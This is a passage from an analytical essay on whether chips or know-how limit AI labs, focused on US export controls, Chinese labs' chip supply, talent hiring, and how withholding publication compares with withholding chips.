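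Start-ups that stayed smaller have mostly done well with small models. Researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded the French lab Mistral AI in spring 2023 and within about five months released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Yet Mistral had no model in the top thirteen of the June 2026 ranking. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. It is a "looped" Transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly. It scored only 20 on the index, but Artificial Analysis found that no model with as few active parameters scored higher. This result with a small model doesn't show what Thinking Machines could build with a leading lab's chips.

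Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. This plan makes the company's progress hard to see from outside.

Other founders gave up their independence. In 2024 the heads of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, who had all come from leading labs, went to work for Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Each moved from a company that had to raise money for chips to one that already owned them in bulk. It is hard to think of anyone who made the opposite move because they had plenty of chips but not enough ideas. Founders often leave big labs, but they then raise billions to buy compute.

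Microsoft and Amazon are poor tests of whether plenty of chips can make up for less know-how. Neither had a model in the top thirteen in June 2026, despite their enormous data centres, but both had spent years supplying compute to OpenAI and Anthropic instead of competing with them at full strength.

### Management, data and goals

Two latecomers and a few start-ups are a small sample, and they differ in much more than chips. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, which would have hurt any company. Meta wanted models it could run cheaply for billions of users. Both companies changed their staff, enlarged their data centres and made deals with companies that could supply training data, Meta with Scale AI and xAI with Cursor. They did all this at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

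Still, the cases are enough to reject the strongest version of Liang's claim, that compute explains every difference between labs. A lab can waste a large compute advantage for a year or more. xAI and Meta had many times as many chips as MiniMax and Moonshot, but both ranked below them for part of 2026.

The binding constraint can differ from lab to lab. A company with 200,000 chips and mediocre software will gain most from fixing the software, while one with 20,000 chips and excellent software will gain most from more chips. Labs with plenty of chips therefore don't show that know-how is the binding constraint for DeepSeek.

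xAI and Meta also closed most of their gap with the leaders within about a year of setting out to do so. This suggests that the leaders' unpublished methods aren't worth a lead of several years over labs that can hire people who already know them. A lab in Hangzhou has a much harder time hiring those people, so the year is a better guide to how long it takes to acquire know-how with money and access than to how long it takes to rediscover it.

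### What a $100 million offer buys

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large and that they weren't simply signing bonuses. Even so, these sums were extraordinary for employees and look like evidence that know-how is worth more than chips.

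Anthropic's lease provides a price for comparison. Reports of how many chips it covers range from 220,000 to 325,000, so Anthropic pays about $46,000 to $68,000 per chip per year. For $100 million, a lab could rent 1,500 to 2,200 chips for a year. The value of those chips depends on how many the lab already has:

| Chips the lab already has | Increase from spending $100 million on chips | Reduction in lag at fifteenfold growth |
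|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7.5 to 11% | 10 to 14 days |
| 200,000 | 0.75 to 1.1% | 1 to 1.5 days |

So for Meta, a researcher paid $100 million was a better purchase than more chips if they sped up its models by only a day or two. The offer doesn't imply that anyone knew a secret that would save Meta years. The same comparison also helps explain why Liang, who had about 20,000 chips, wanted to spend his new money on hardware.

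Meta could have been paying for secrets, for skill, or to keep researchers away from OpenAI. Secrets seem the least likely to justify so many large offers, because a second person who knows OpenAI's training recipe is worth much less than the first, unless each knows a different part. Methods also go out of date, sometimes within weeks, while a skilled researcher will keep having ideas. Meta's first model after the hiring drive came close to the leaders, which might reflect either borrowed recipes or competent people with plenty of chips.

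Hiring a rival's staff can weaken it only if losing people hurts a lab that still has its chips. Google may be an example. Axios reported in August 2026 that Google had lost many of its top AI people, including its chief scientist, and had setbacks with its Gemini model. The report doesn't show that the departures caused the setbacks, and Google was releasing new Gemini 4 models by November. OpenAI didn't obviously slow down either after Meta made offers to its staff.

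### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

xAI accused OpenAI of acquiring its secrets by hiring its staff. The suit, which it filed in September 2025, alleged that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to OpenAI. The supposed flow was from a latecomer to a leader, so xAI at least thought that it had methods OpenAI would want.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI also had not alleged that the employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI, according to *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (Claims Journal, 2026).

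The second version concentrated on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer. Lin dismissed it on 15 June, this time permanently. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about Grok, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. xAI also sued Li separately, and the FBI investigated him. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, had said in February that a conviction could give xAI an official finding of theft to use against OpenAI (Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, 2026). That depended on xAI avoiding a permanent dismissal of its case against OpenAI, which it did not.

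The rulings matter more for how easily know-how can move between labs than for whether xAI's methods were valuable, a question the case never reached. Lin held that asking a new recruit about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). American law also lets a company take apart a rival's product to learn how it works, or piece a method together from public information, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) explains. A leading lab can sue an engineer who takes its source code, but it will struggle to stop a competitor from hiring the people who remember which experiments worked.

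## What happened when chip supply changed

Since October 2022, the United States has repeatedly changed which chips Chinese companies can buy or rent, usually tightening the limits but sometimes loosening them. These changes come close to an experiment on chip supply, and nobody can run a similar one on know-how. If chips are the binding constraint, the lag should grow some time after supply falls and shrink some time after it rises.

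The results are hard to interpret because changes in chip supply take time to affect models. A lab that can't buy new chips still has its old ones, and labs take months to go from getting chips to releasing a model trained on them. The last column of the table gives rough dates for the earliest models that each change could have affected.

| Date | Change in supply | How Chinese companies adapted | Earliest effect on models |
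|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US bans sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Stockpiles; the slightly weaker A800 and H800 | Late 2023 |
| October 2023 | US extends the ban to the A800 and H800 | Stockpiles; the much weaker H20; overseas rental; smuggling | Late 2024 |
| April to August 2025 | US stops H20 sales, then allows them again; Beijing discourages purchases | Stockpiles; overseas rental; Huawei chips | Late 2025, mainly in serving users |
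| January 2026 | US allows sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Few chips arrive, because Beijing limits imports | Early 2027 |
| November 2026 | US requires licences for overseas data centres that rent many chips to Chinese companies | Cancelled deals; smaller models | Spring 2027 |

### Stockpiles and weaker chips

The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links between its chips and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 does the arithmetic for training a language model as fast as the H100.

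DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and, according to its technical report, set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores to manage traffic between chips. Even if the H800's slower links made all of that necessary, a 15% loss of computing power would add only about three weeks to a follower's lag when the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

DeepSeek's V3 came out in December 2024, 14 months after the United States banned exports of the H800 to China. Chinese labs trained their 2024 models mostly on chips they had bought before the 2023 rule, so those models are weak evidence of the rule's effect.

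The H20 was a bigger step down, doing arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is writing text for users. The three months without H20 sales in 2025 therefore threatened the supply of chips for serving customers more than for pre-training.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

Letting China buy better chips should have been the more informative experiment. The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20, so a sudden supply of H200s should shorten the lag if a lack of chips is holding followers back.

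Hardly any of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China by July 2026, although the United States had allowed some sales (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the chips, and Washington eased its licensing policy in January 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

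ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 chips in August. Each company's licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

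By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. Those 600,000 chips would draw about 420 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is more than all of xAI's first Colossus. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China without saying why or for how long. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company had also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

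The figure of 600,000 looks too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies having 10,000 each. Another 600,000 would have cost about $18 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded them as sales yet, or somebody may have miscounted.

If the chips do exist, they could have made a real difference. An even split among the ten buyers would give each one 60,000. A lab with 20,000 chips, like DeepSeek, would then have 80,000, an increase worth four to six months of lag at recent growth rates. The 10,000 that did arrive would be worth only one to two months to a lab that size, and less to a larger company like ByteDance.

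In this case Beijing was withholding the chips. Its officials may think that protecting Chinese chipmakers is worth a few extra months of lag, or they may not believe that more chips would shorten the lag. Either way, part of the 2026 shortage was China's choice, and nobody could observe the effect of a large legal supply of H200s.

### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can use one in another country over the internet. US law didn't restrict this until November 2026. Earlier that month, Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reported that the company mainly wanted the chips to serve users but also asked about clusters for training.

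Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so the true number could be anywhere from half of DeepSeek's stock to more than ten times that stock.

Most of the public evidence about individual labs concerns Moonshot. In July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, part of Nvidia's banned Blackwell generation, and used more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia answered requests for comment. Four months later, documents surfaced that appeared to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. *Documents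 show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes them.

If the 32 servers have the usual eight chips each, they would hold 256, which isn't enough to matter much for a model the size of Kimi K3. The chips in Thailand could matter much more, but Kratsios didn't say how many there were. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) links to a report of another small case, in which Chinese filings tied a site in Shanghai to a single rack of GB300s used as collateral for a $14 million loan. Lenders don't usually accept collateral they expect the authorities to seize, so the owner probably wasn't very worried about being caught.

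Moonshot had the shortest lag of the main Chinese labs in mid-2026, at 4.4 months, while DeepSeek's was 7.7 to 8.6 months. Moonshot's access to Blackwell chips might explain the difference, as might its alleged distillation of Claude. The chip explanation is weaker if DeepSeek also had Blackwells, which it may have, since Liang said it could get noncompliant chips.

### The rule on remote access

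On 19 November 2026 the United States tried to close the rental route. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, now requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with headquarters in China. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts renting them out in this way. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

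Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second times the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H200s reach the threshold. Newer Blackwell chips score at least twice as much, so a few hundred reach it.

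A lab can do plenty of research with 760 H200s. With the chips running at 35% of their top speed, it could repeat all the published experiments behind DeepSeek's latent attention in about a week. Training DeepSeek-V3 would take nearly five months, and training a model as large as Kimi K3 would take far longer. The limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that work as a unit, so a lab could in principle rent small clusters in several unconnected places. Those clusters would be enough for experiments and for serving users, but a big training run needs its chips close together. The rule therefore restricts final training runs the most, although Z.ai and MiniMax were further behind OpenAI in compute for experiments than for final runs.

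It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media user. ByteDance and Alibaba run very large ones, so outsiders will struggle to tell what the chips they rent are being used for. Smaller labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai have no recommender systems that would justify renting a large cluster.

Companies reacted within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the end of October, renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour, so $150 million would have paid for about 2,200 of them for a year or 740 for three years. By 24 November, the price had fallen 7%, and Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace the Chinese ones. The fall in rents suggests that not everyone expected to get around the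 rule, though prices can move for other reasons over a few weeks.

Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. A lab in the middle of a training run may be able to finish it, so we can't learn much about the rule's effect on models before spring 2027.

### Whether the lag moved

The lag between Chinese models and the frontier hasn't changed much. Epoch AI put it at seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, and the main Chinese models released in mid-2026 trailed by 4.4 to 8.6 months. The lag didn't obviously jump after any of the chip rules. But there is no good baseline from before the rules, because Epoch AI's average begins in 2023, after the first ban.

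A steady lag does show that the controls never came close to freezing Chinese labs' compute. Suppose a follower keeps up with the leader in know-how but gets no more chips, while the leader's compute grows fivefold a year. The follower's lag then grows by five to seven months every year. Four years of that would have put Chinese labs at least a year and a half further behind than they were in 2022. Distillation could have hidden some of that added lag, but probably not all of it, since the "several-fold" saving that Epoch AI guesses at would make up for less than a year.

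In May 2025, about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of large AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, a ratio of five to one. The database misses most of the world's chips and counts them by location, so a chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. The gap between individual American and Chinese labs is wider, ten- to twentyfold by most estimates, partly because China divides its chips among so many companies. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so", and guessed with low confidence that the gap in total compute hadn't changed much. It thought this was why the capability gap hadn't changed much either.

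Chinese labs' chip supply kept growing at close to the American pace. The export controls may still have slowed the labs down, but the steady lag doesn't settle whether the controls did.

Chinese labs' seven-month lag is consistent with the chip controls having either failed or worked. If the controls failed, the labs got every chip they could pay for, by renting, smuggling or buying whatever Nvidia was still allowed to sell. They trail because they have less money, and they would trail by seven months under free trade too. If the controls worked, the labs would have had more chips without them. Aschenbrenner guesses that the controls triple the cost of compute. If so, a lab with the same budget would have three times the compute without the controls, and its lag would be only about two to three and a half months.

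People who say that "China caught up anyway" and people who say that "China is still behind" are often looking at the same number. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know how many chips Chinese labs would have bought without controls, which benchmarks don't measure.

Comparing the lag before and after each rule can also mislead because of the rules' timing. The US government stopped H20 sales three months after DeepSeek released R1, and restricted remote access four months after Moonshot released Kimi K3. If officials tend to act when a Chinese lab has just done unusually well, the next models will often look worse by comparison even if the rule has no effect.

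Mistral, a follower outside China, can buy any chip that Nvidia sells, yet it ranked below several Chinese labs in June 2026. Freedom from export controls evidently isn't enough for a lab to keep up. But Mistral has less money and fewer engineers than Alibaba, so it is a poor guide to how a Chinese lab would do without the controls.

### Late releases and smaller models

More direct evidence comes from what labs couldn't do or did late. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek conceded that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek planned to fix this by scaling up pre-training. The report is a better source than an interview because DeepSeek's researchers were explaining a specific weakness to other researchers. Their explanation is plausible, since storing facts takes up capacity in a model, and a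 clever training method does little to make up for missing ones.

Liang has said that he sizes DeepSeek's models to fit his chips, and Moonshot turned away subscribers in July 2026 when it ran out of capacity. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date, and its delay is harder to attribute to a single cause. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, attributes the delay partly to American labs' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

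The one delay that had already happened came at least partly from losing access to American models' outputs. The new chip rule can't have caused much of it, because the rule took effect only on 19 November. The same person expected the rule to cause the next delay. Z.ai had hoped to finish and release the model by the end of the year, but the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

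In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that holds up in independent tests, it is a good example of know-how making up for a shortage of chips. Z.ai still wants the bigger model, which suggests that the new design doesn't fully replace scale.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. According to The Business Times, the company thinks this could stretch to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so a delay that long would push its successor from around January 2027 to July or later.

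If computing power alone sets Moonshot's schedule, the expected doubling of the interval means that about half of its compute is abroad. Losing half would ordinarily add two to three months to a lab's lag, rather than six. Moonshot would have to wait longer because it won't settle for a smaller model. It wants Kimi K4 to be much bigger than K3 and was already seeking more Blackwell chips for it in July, as Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

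Slower releases also leave users with older models for longer. K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out. A model that starts 4.4 months behind and is replaced after six months is 7.4 months behind on average over its life. If it is replaced after a year, the average is 10.4 months, even if the replacement is also 4.4 months behind at release.

These figures come from unnamed people and describe the worst case, a complete loss of access. Moonshot may get some licences, find sellers who don't ask for them, or rent below the limit. If Moonshot expects to disappoint its investors, it also has reason to blame Washington in advance.

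DeepSeek provides a test of the opposite case, an increase in chip supply. Most of its roughly 20,000 chips arrived in the two months before Liang met investors in May 2026, so its chip count at least doubled. Leaders whose compute grows fivefold a year add about 30% in two months. DeepSeek's compute relative to theirs therefore rose by a factor of at least 1.5, which should shorten its lag by one to two months or more once it has trained a new flagship model on the new chips. V4 Flash 0731 trailed by about a month less than V4-Pro, but it came too soon to test this, and a one-month change is within the error of the index.

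### When Huawei could end the shortage

Huawei makes the most important Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is fewer than the number Anthropic now rents from SpaceX, and each Huawei chip is slower than Nvidia's best. Kessler had some reason to give a low figure, because a low figure makes his controls look effective. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026.

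According to ChinaTalk, Huawei allocated 16,000 of its newer Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than the larger internet companies got. On paper, an Ascend 950 does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so the allocation is equivalent to around 8,000 H100s. The 16,000 chips are 8% of the 200,000 Huawei chips that Liang said he needed to match the size of the biggest American model.

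In the leaked minutes that Zhang describes, Liang considered Huawei's new SuperPod, which links a large number of Ascend 950s into one system, comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. DeepSeek has written its own programming language to depend less on Nvidia's software, and reportedly loses only 1 to 2% of performance by using it. Liang expected most of the remaining software problems to be solved within a year. The main obstacle was that Huawei couldn't make enough chips.

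Yet he was buying Huawei's chips mainly to support a Chinese supplier, since DeepSeek could get others elsewhere. The investors could ask about anything, and they asked most often about training on Chinese chips, so they evidently weren't convinced. Serving users on Huawei chips is easier than training a frontier model on them, because a training run ties thousands of chips together for months and a fault in any part can stall it.

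Chinese suppliers can dominate the market without making enough chips to meet demand. James argues that the H200 came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips already dominated the market. But if Huawei's chips were plentiful, Moonshot would have had little reason to look for Nvidia's in Europe.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end are vague. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because chip production is hard to expand quickly. It is much less sure about later years, and it sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government wants to build up the country's computing power.

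The arithmetic supports the pessimism about the near term. To close a tenfold gap in three years while the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, a Chinese lab would have to increase its compute almost elevenfold a year. To close the gap in five years, it would need eightfold growth a year. National stocks of chips grow more slowly than the largest training runs, so the industry as a whole could catch up with slower growth. But going from Kessler's 200,000 chips to Huawei's 600,000 is a threefold increase, and at that rate China would still fall further behind a leader growing fivefold.

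## Withholding publication compared with withholding chips

Export controls cause only part of the chip shortage at Chinese labs, and secrecy causes only part of their shortage of know-how. Chips could therefore be the binding constraint even if chip controls slow followers no more than secrecy does.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called guarding the labs' discoveries "a much bigger deal than export controls on compute". By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting the millions of chips it would need for the most powerful AI.

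The table compares the two restrictions. Its delays are rough, and assume that the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold to fiftyfold a year.

| | Withholding publication | Withholding chips |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the delay | About 2 to 5 months | About 3 to 5 months from the controls, out of 9 to 13 from the whole shortage |
| Time before it bites | A few months | A year or more for purchases, months for rentals |
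| How long it lasts | Weeks to years for each secret | Until China can make enough chips |
| How it leaks | Staff, spies, products, distillation | Rental, smuggling, weaker chips |
| Who else it hits | Rival leaders, universities, safety researchers | Other Chinese chip users, Nvidia, data centres in third countries |
| Cost to the leader | Slower research | Almost none for labs, lost sales for chipmakers |
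| Ease of enforcement | One leak is enough to lose a secret | Small leaks matter little, but the routes are many |

### Size of the delay

At the growth rates used so far, each month of delay in getting all methods adds 12 to 18 days to a follower's lag, because compute keeps growing in the meantime. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1. If all methods took that long to reach followers, secrecy would add about two months to their lag. If they took nine months, it would add up to five. A follower has to wait the full delay for any method that compute can't replace.

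For chip controls, the best available figure is still Aschenbrenner's guess of a factor of three, which implies a delay of 3.4 to 4.9 months. He made it in 2024, before the United States restricted remote access. If the true factor is now five, the controls delay followers by five to seven months.

The two restrictions have surprisingly similar effects. The shortage of chips is much larger than the shortage of methods, but the restriction on chips causes only part of it. Chinese labs would still have far fewer chips than OpenAI if Nvidia could sell to them freely.

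### When they take hold and how long they last

A lab that stops publishing delays its followers from the day they would have read the paper, and the delay reaches their released models one training run, or a few months, later. Chip controls usually take longer to affect models because followers can use stockpiled chips. Followers can't stockpile rented computing, so the remote-access rule may affect models by spring 2027.

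Each secret eventually gets out or goes out of date, so a leader has to keep making discoveries to keep its advantage. Chip controls don't need this kind of renewal, but governments do have to fix flaws in them. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, the drafters of the 2022 rule underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied too much on limiting how fast chips exchange data, a speed that manufacturers could understate or let buyers adjust after the sale. The controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories at the 14- to 16-nanometre level, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a much more advanced 7-nanometre processor made in China.

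The restrictions also differ in how easily a government or lab can reverse a decision to lift them. A lab can publish a secret method at any time, but it can't take the method back afterwards. The US government can't recall an H200 it has let Nvidia sell either, but the chip will be obsolete in a few years, while a follower lab can use a good method in every model it trains from then on.

### Leaks and enforcement

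Partial enforcement is much more useful for chips than for secrets. A server smuggled into China adds only its own computing power, but a single leaked method lets the follower get more out of every chip it owns.

Suppose 20 people know a method and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is 64%. If the lab halves the number who know, the chance only falls to 40%, whereas halving the number of smuggled chips halves the benefit to the buyer.

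Espionage is also cheap compared with hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a standard operation by a leading cyber power as about 100 specialists working for a year with state backing and a budget of up to $10 million. They say the top countries can run more than 100 of these a year. Amodei estimates that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, $10 million would buy about 500 chips.

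Amodei argued that smuggling has a natural limit, because a country could hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. The estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 is consistent with this, since they would be worth about $3 billion at his prices. American prosecutors have since accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Because that is only one case, the total may be closer to his limit than he expected.

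His limit also doesn't apply to rented chips, which never cross a border. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access over the cloud a path of least resistance for companies that can't import chips. To close this route, governments have to require data centre operators to find out who their customers are and what they use the chips for.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate's banking committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he added that Nvidia had built software to help detect diverted chips, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

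Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so the US government can monitor them more easily than a lab can track everyone who has heard about its training recipe. US rules presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, which brings them under the controls. The November 2026 rule gives factories that make chips for unapproved designers fewer ways to show that the chips are meant for something else, according to Morrison Foerster.

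The same rule moved the government further from protecting know-how by removing an export classification for the trained parameters of certain AI models. That classification was created in January 2025 under a broader rule that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The government has therefore left most of the protection of models and methods to the labs.

### Who pays

Withholding publication affects everyone outside the lab. A university in Ohio, a company in Hangzhou and every rival American lab all lose access to an unpublished method. Chip controls target a country instead, but they can't be much narrower than that. Amodei wrote that he didn't want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI, only military dominance. But a hospital and an army can use the same chip, and so can the data centres in Malaysia or Brazil that now need licences.

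Security measures that protect a leading lab's secrets also slow its own researchers. Aschenbrenner argued that a single lab will resist slowing down if its rivals don't, but that the country would be better off accepting a 10% slowdown than losing its secrets.

A 10% loss means a lab's methods fall 1.2 months further behind schedule every year. If the new security delays followers' access to those methods by an extra three months, the slowdown would use up that advantage in two and a half years. It would take longer if followers get most of their methods from the leader, because then they slow down too. His bargain looks much better if, as he assumed, the alternative is losing everything immediately.

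The true figure could be well above or below 10%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The lowest two are ordinary good practice, such as encrypting disks and telling only the relevant teams about sensitive research. The third, meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, begins to hinder researchers. The fifth could involve on-site living quarters and travel restrictions, and might take years to set up. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that the top levels would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense.

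The leading labs lose almost nothing from chip controls and may even benefit, since a chip that Nvidia can't sell in Shenzhen is available to a lab in San Francisco. Chipmakers lose sales instead. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that overly broad controls would reduce American companies' sales while doing little for American leadership in AI.

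The people making these arguments mostly favour the restriction that burdens someone else. Amodei runs a lab and wants chip controls, while Huang sells chips and wants to keep selling them. Both could still be right, but neither is a neutral judge of how the two restrictions compare.

### What further restrictions would add

These are all average effects, which compare a world with the restriction to a world without it. A government or lab deciding what to do next needs the marginal effect, which is what one more step would add. The two can be very different, since later steps may add much less than the first.

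Leading labs already publish few of the methods behind their best models, so if they stopped publishing entirely, followers would lose little. A lab that wants to withhold more has to prevent leaks, through better security and stricter rules for staff, or limit what customers can learn from its models' outputs.

Limits on model outputs look more valuable than better security. If distillation helps a follower as much as tripling its compute, blocking it completely would add 3.4 to 4.9 months to the follower's lag. Security that kept methods secret for an extra three months would add only five to eight weeks. However, a lab can't block distillation completely while it sells its model, and tighter limits will annoy some honest customers.

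Washington has already stopped most direct chip sales, apart from those it licenses. The next steps are to close the rental and smuggling routes and restrict chipmaking tools. Moonshot's lag might grow by two to three months if it lost all its overseas compute, and by less if it lost only part.

Restricting chipmaking tools would barely affect today's models but might matter most in the 2030s. Anthropic wants tighter rules on the deep ultraviolet machines that Chinese factories use to print chips, and on servicing them. A ban on servicing should affect production sooner than a ban on sales, because factories already have machines but can't run them forever without parts and maintenance. Amodei also opposes selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

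Based on these guesses, hindering distillation is probably the best next step against Chinese labs, and restricting chip rental is a close second. But if distillation saves only a factor of two, the two steps are equally valuable. No one has measured either well enough to rank them confidently.

Politicians have focused on chips. When the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule in November, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it showed America was serious about closing loopholes (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). At Huang's hearing before the Senate Banking Committee, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut". The leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia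 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

### Amodei's case

Amodei wrote his essay days after DeepSeek released R1, when many people took the model as proof that chip controls had failed. He thought it was an ordinary result. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 was also about twofold worse than the best American models of the year before, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much to train. By that reckoning, DeepSeek had at best kept up with the trend, though it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to reach the lower cost.

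He also denied that better efficiency reduces the need for chips. He uses "2x compute multiplier" for an improvement that halves the compute needed for a given result. A lab that finds one spends as much as before, or more, on a better model, because better models are worth so much. So if every lab knows a method that saves compute, they can all build better models, and the lab with more chips stays ahead.

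Reasoning models seemed to be an exception. Amodei explained that in early 2025 labs were spending so little on the new kind of reinforcement learning that a follower with a good base model could catch up for perhaps a million dollars. He expected this to stop once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions. He thought chip controls would then determine whether only the United States had the most powerful AI or China had it too.

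The first half of this forecast has held up well. Amodei thought DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as the major American labs, and that the controls would widen the gap greatly in the next generation of data centres. In 2026 Liang put DeepSeek's compute at a twentieth of America's. The comparison is loose, because Amodei relied on a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, which Liang's figure contradicts, but the gap does seem to have widened.

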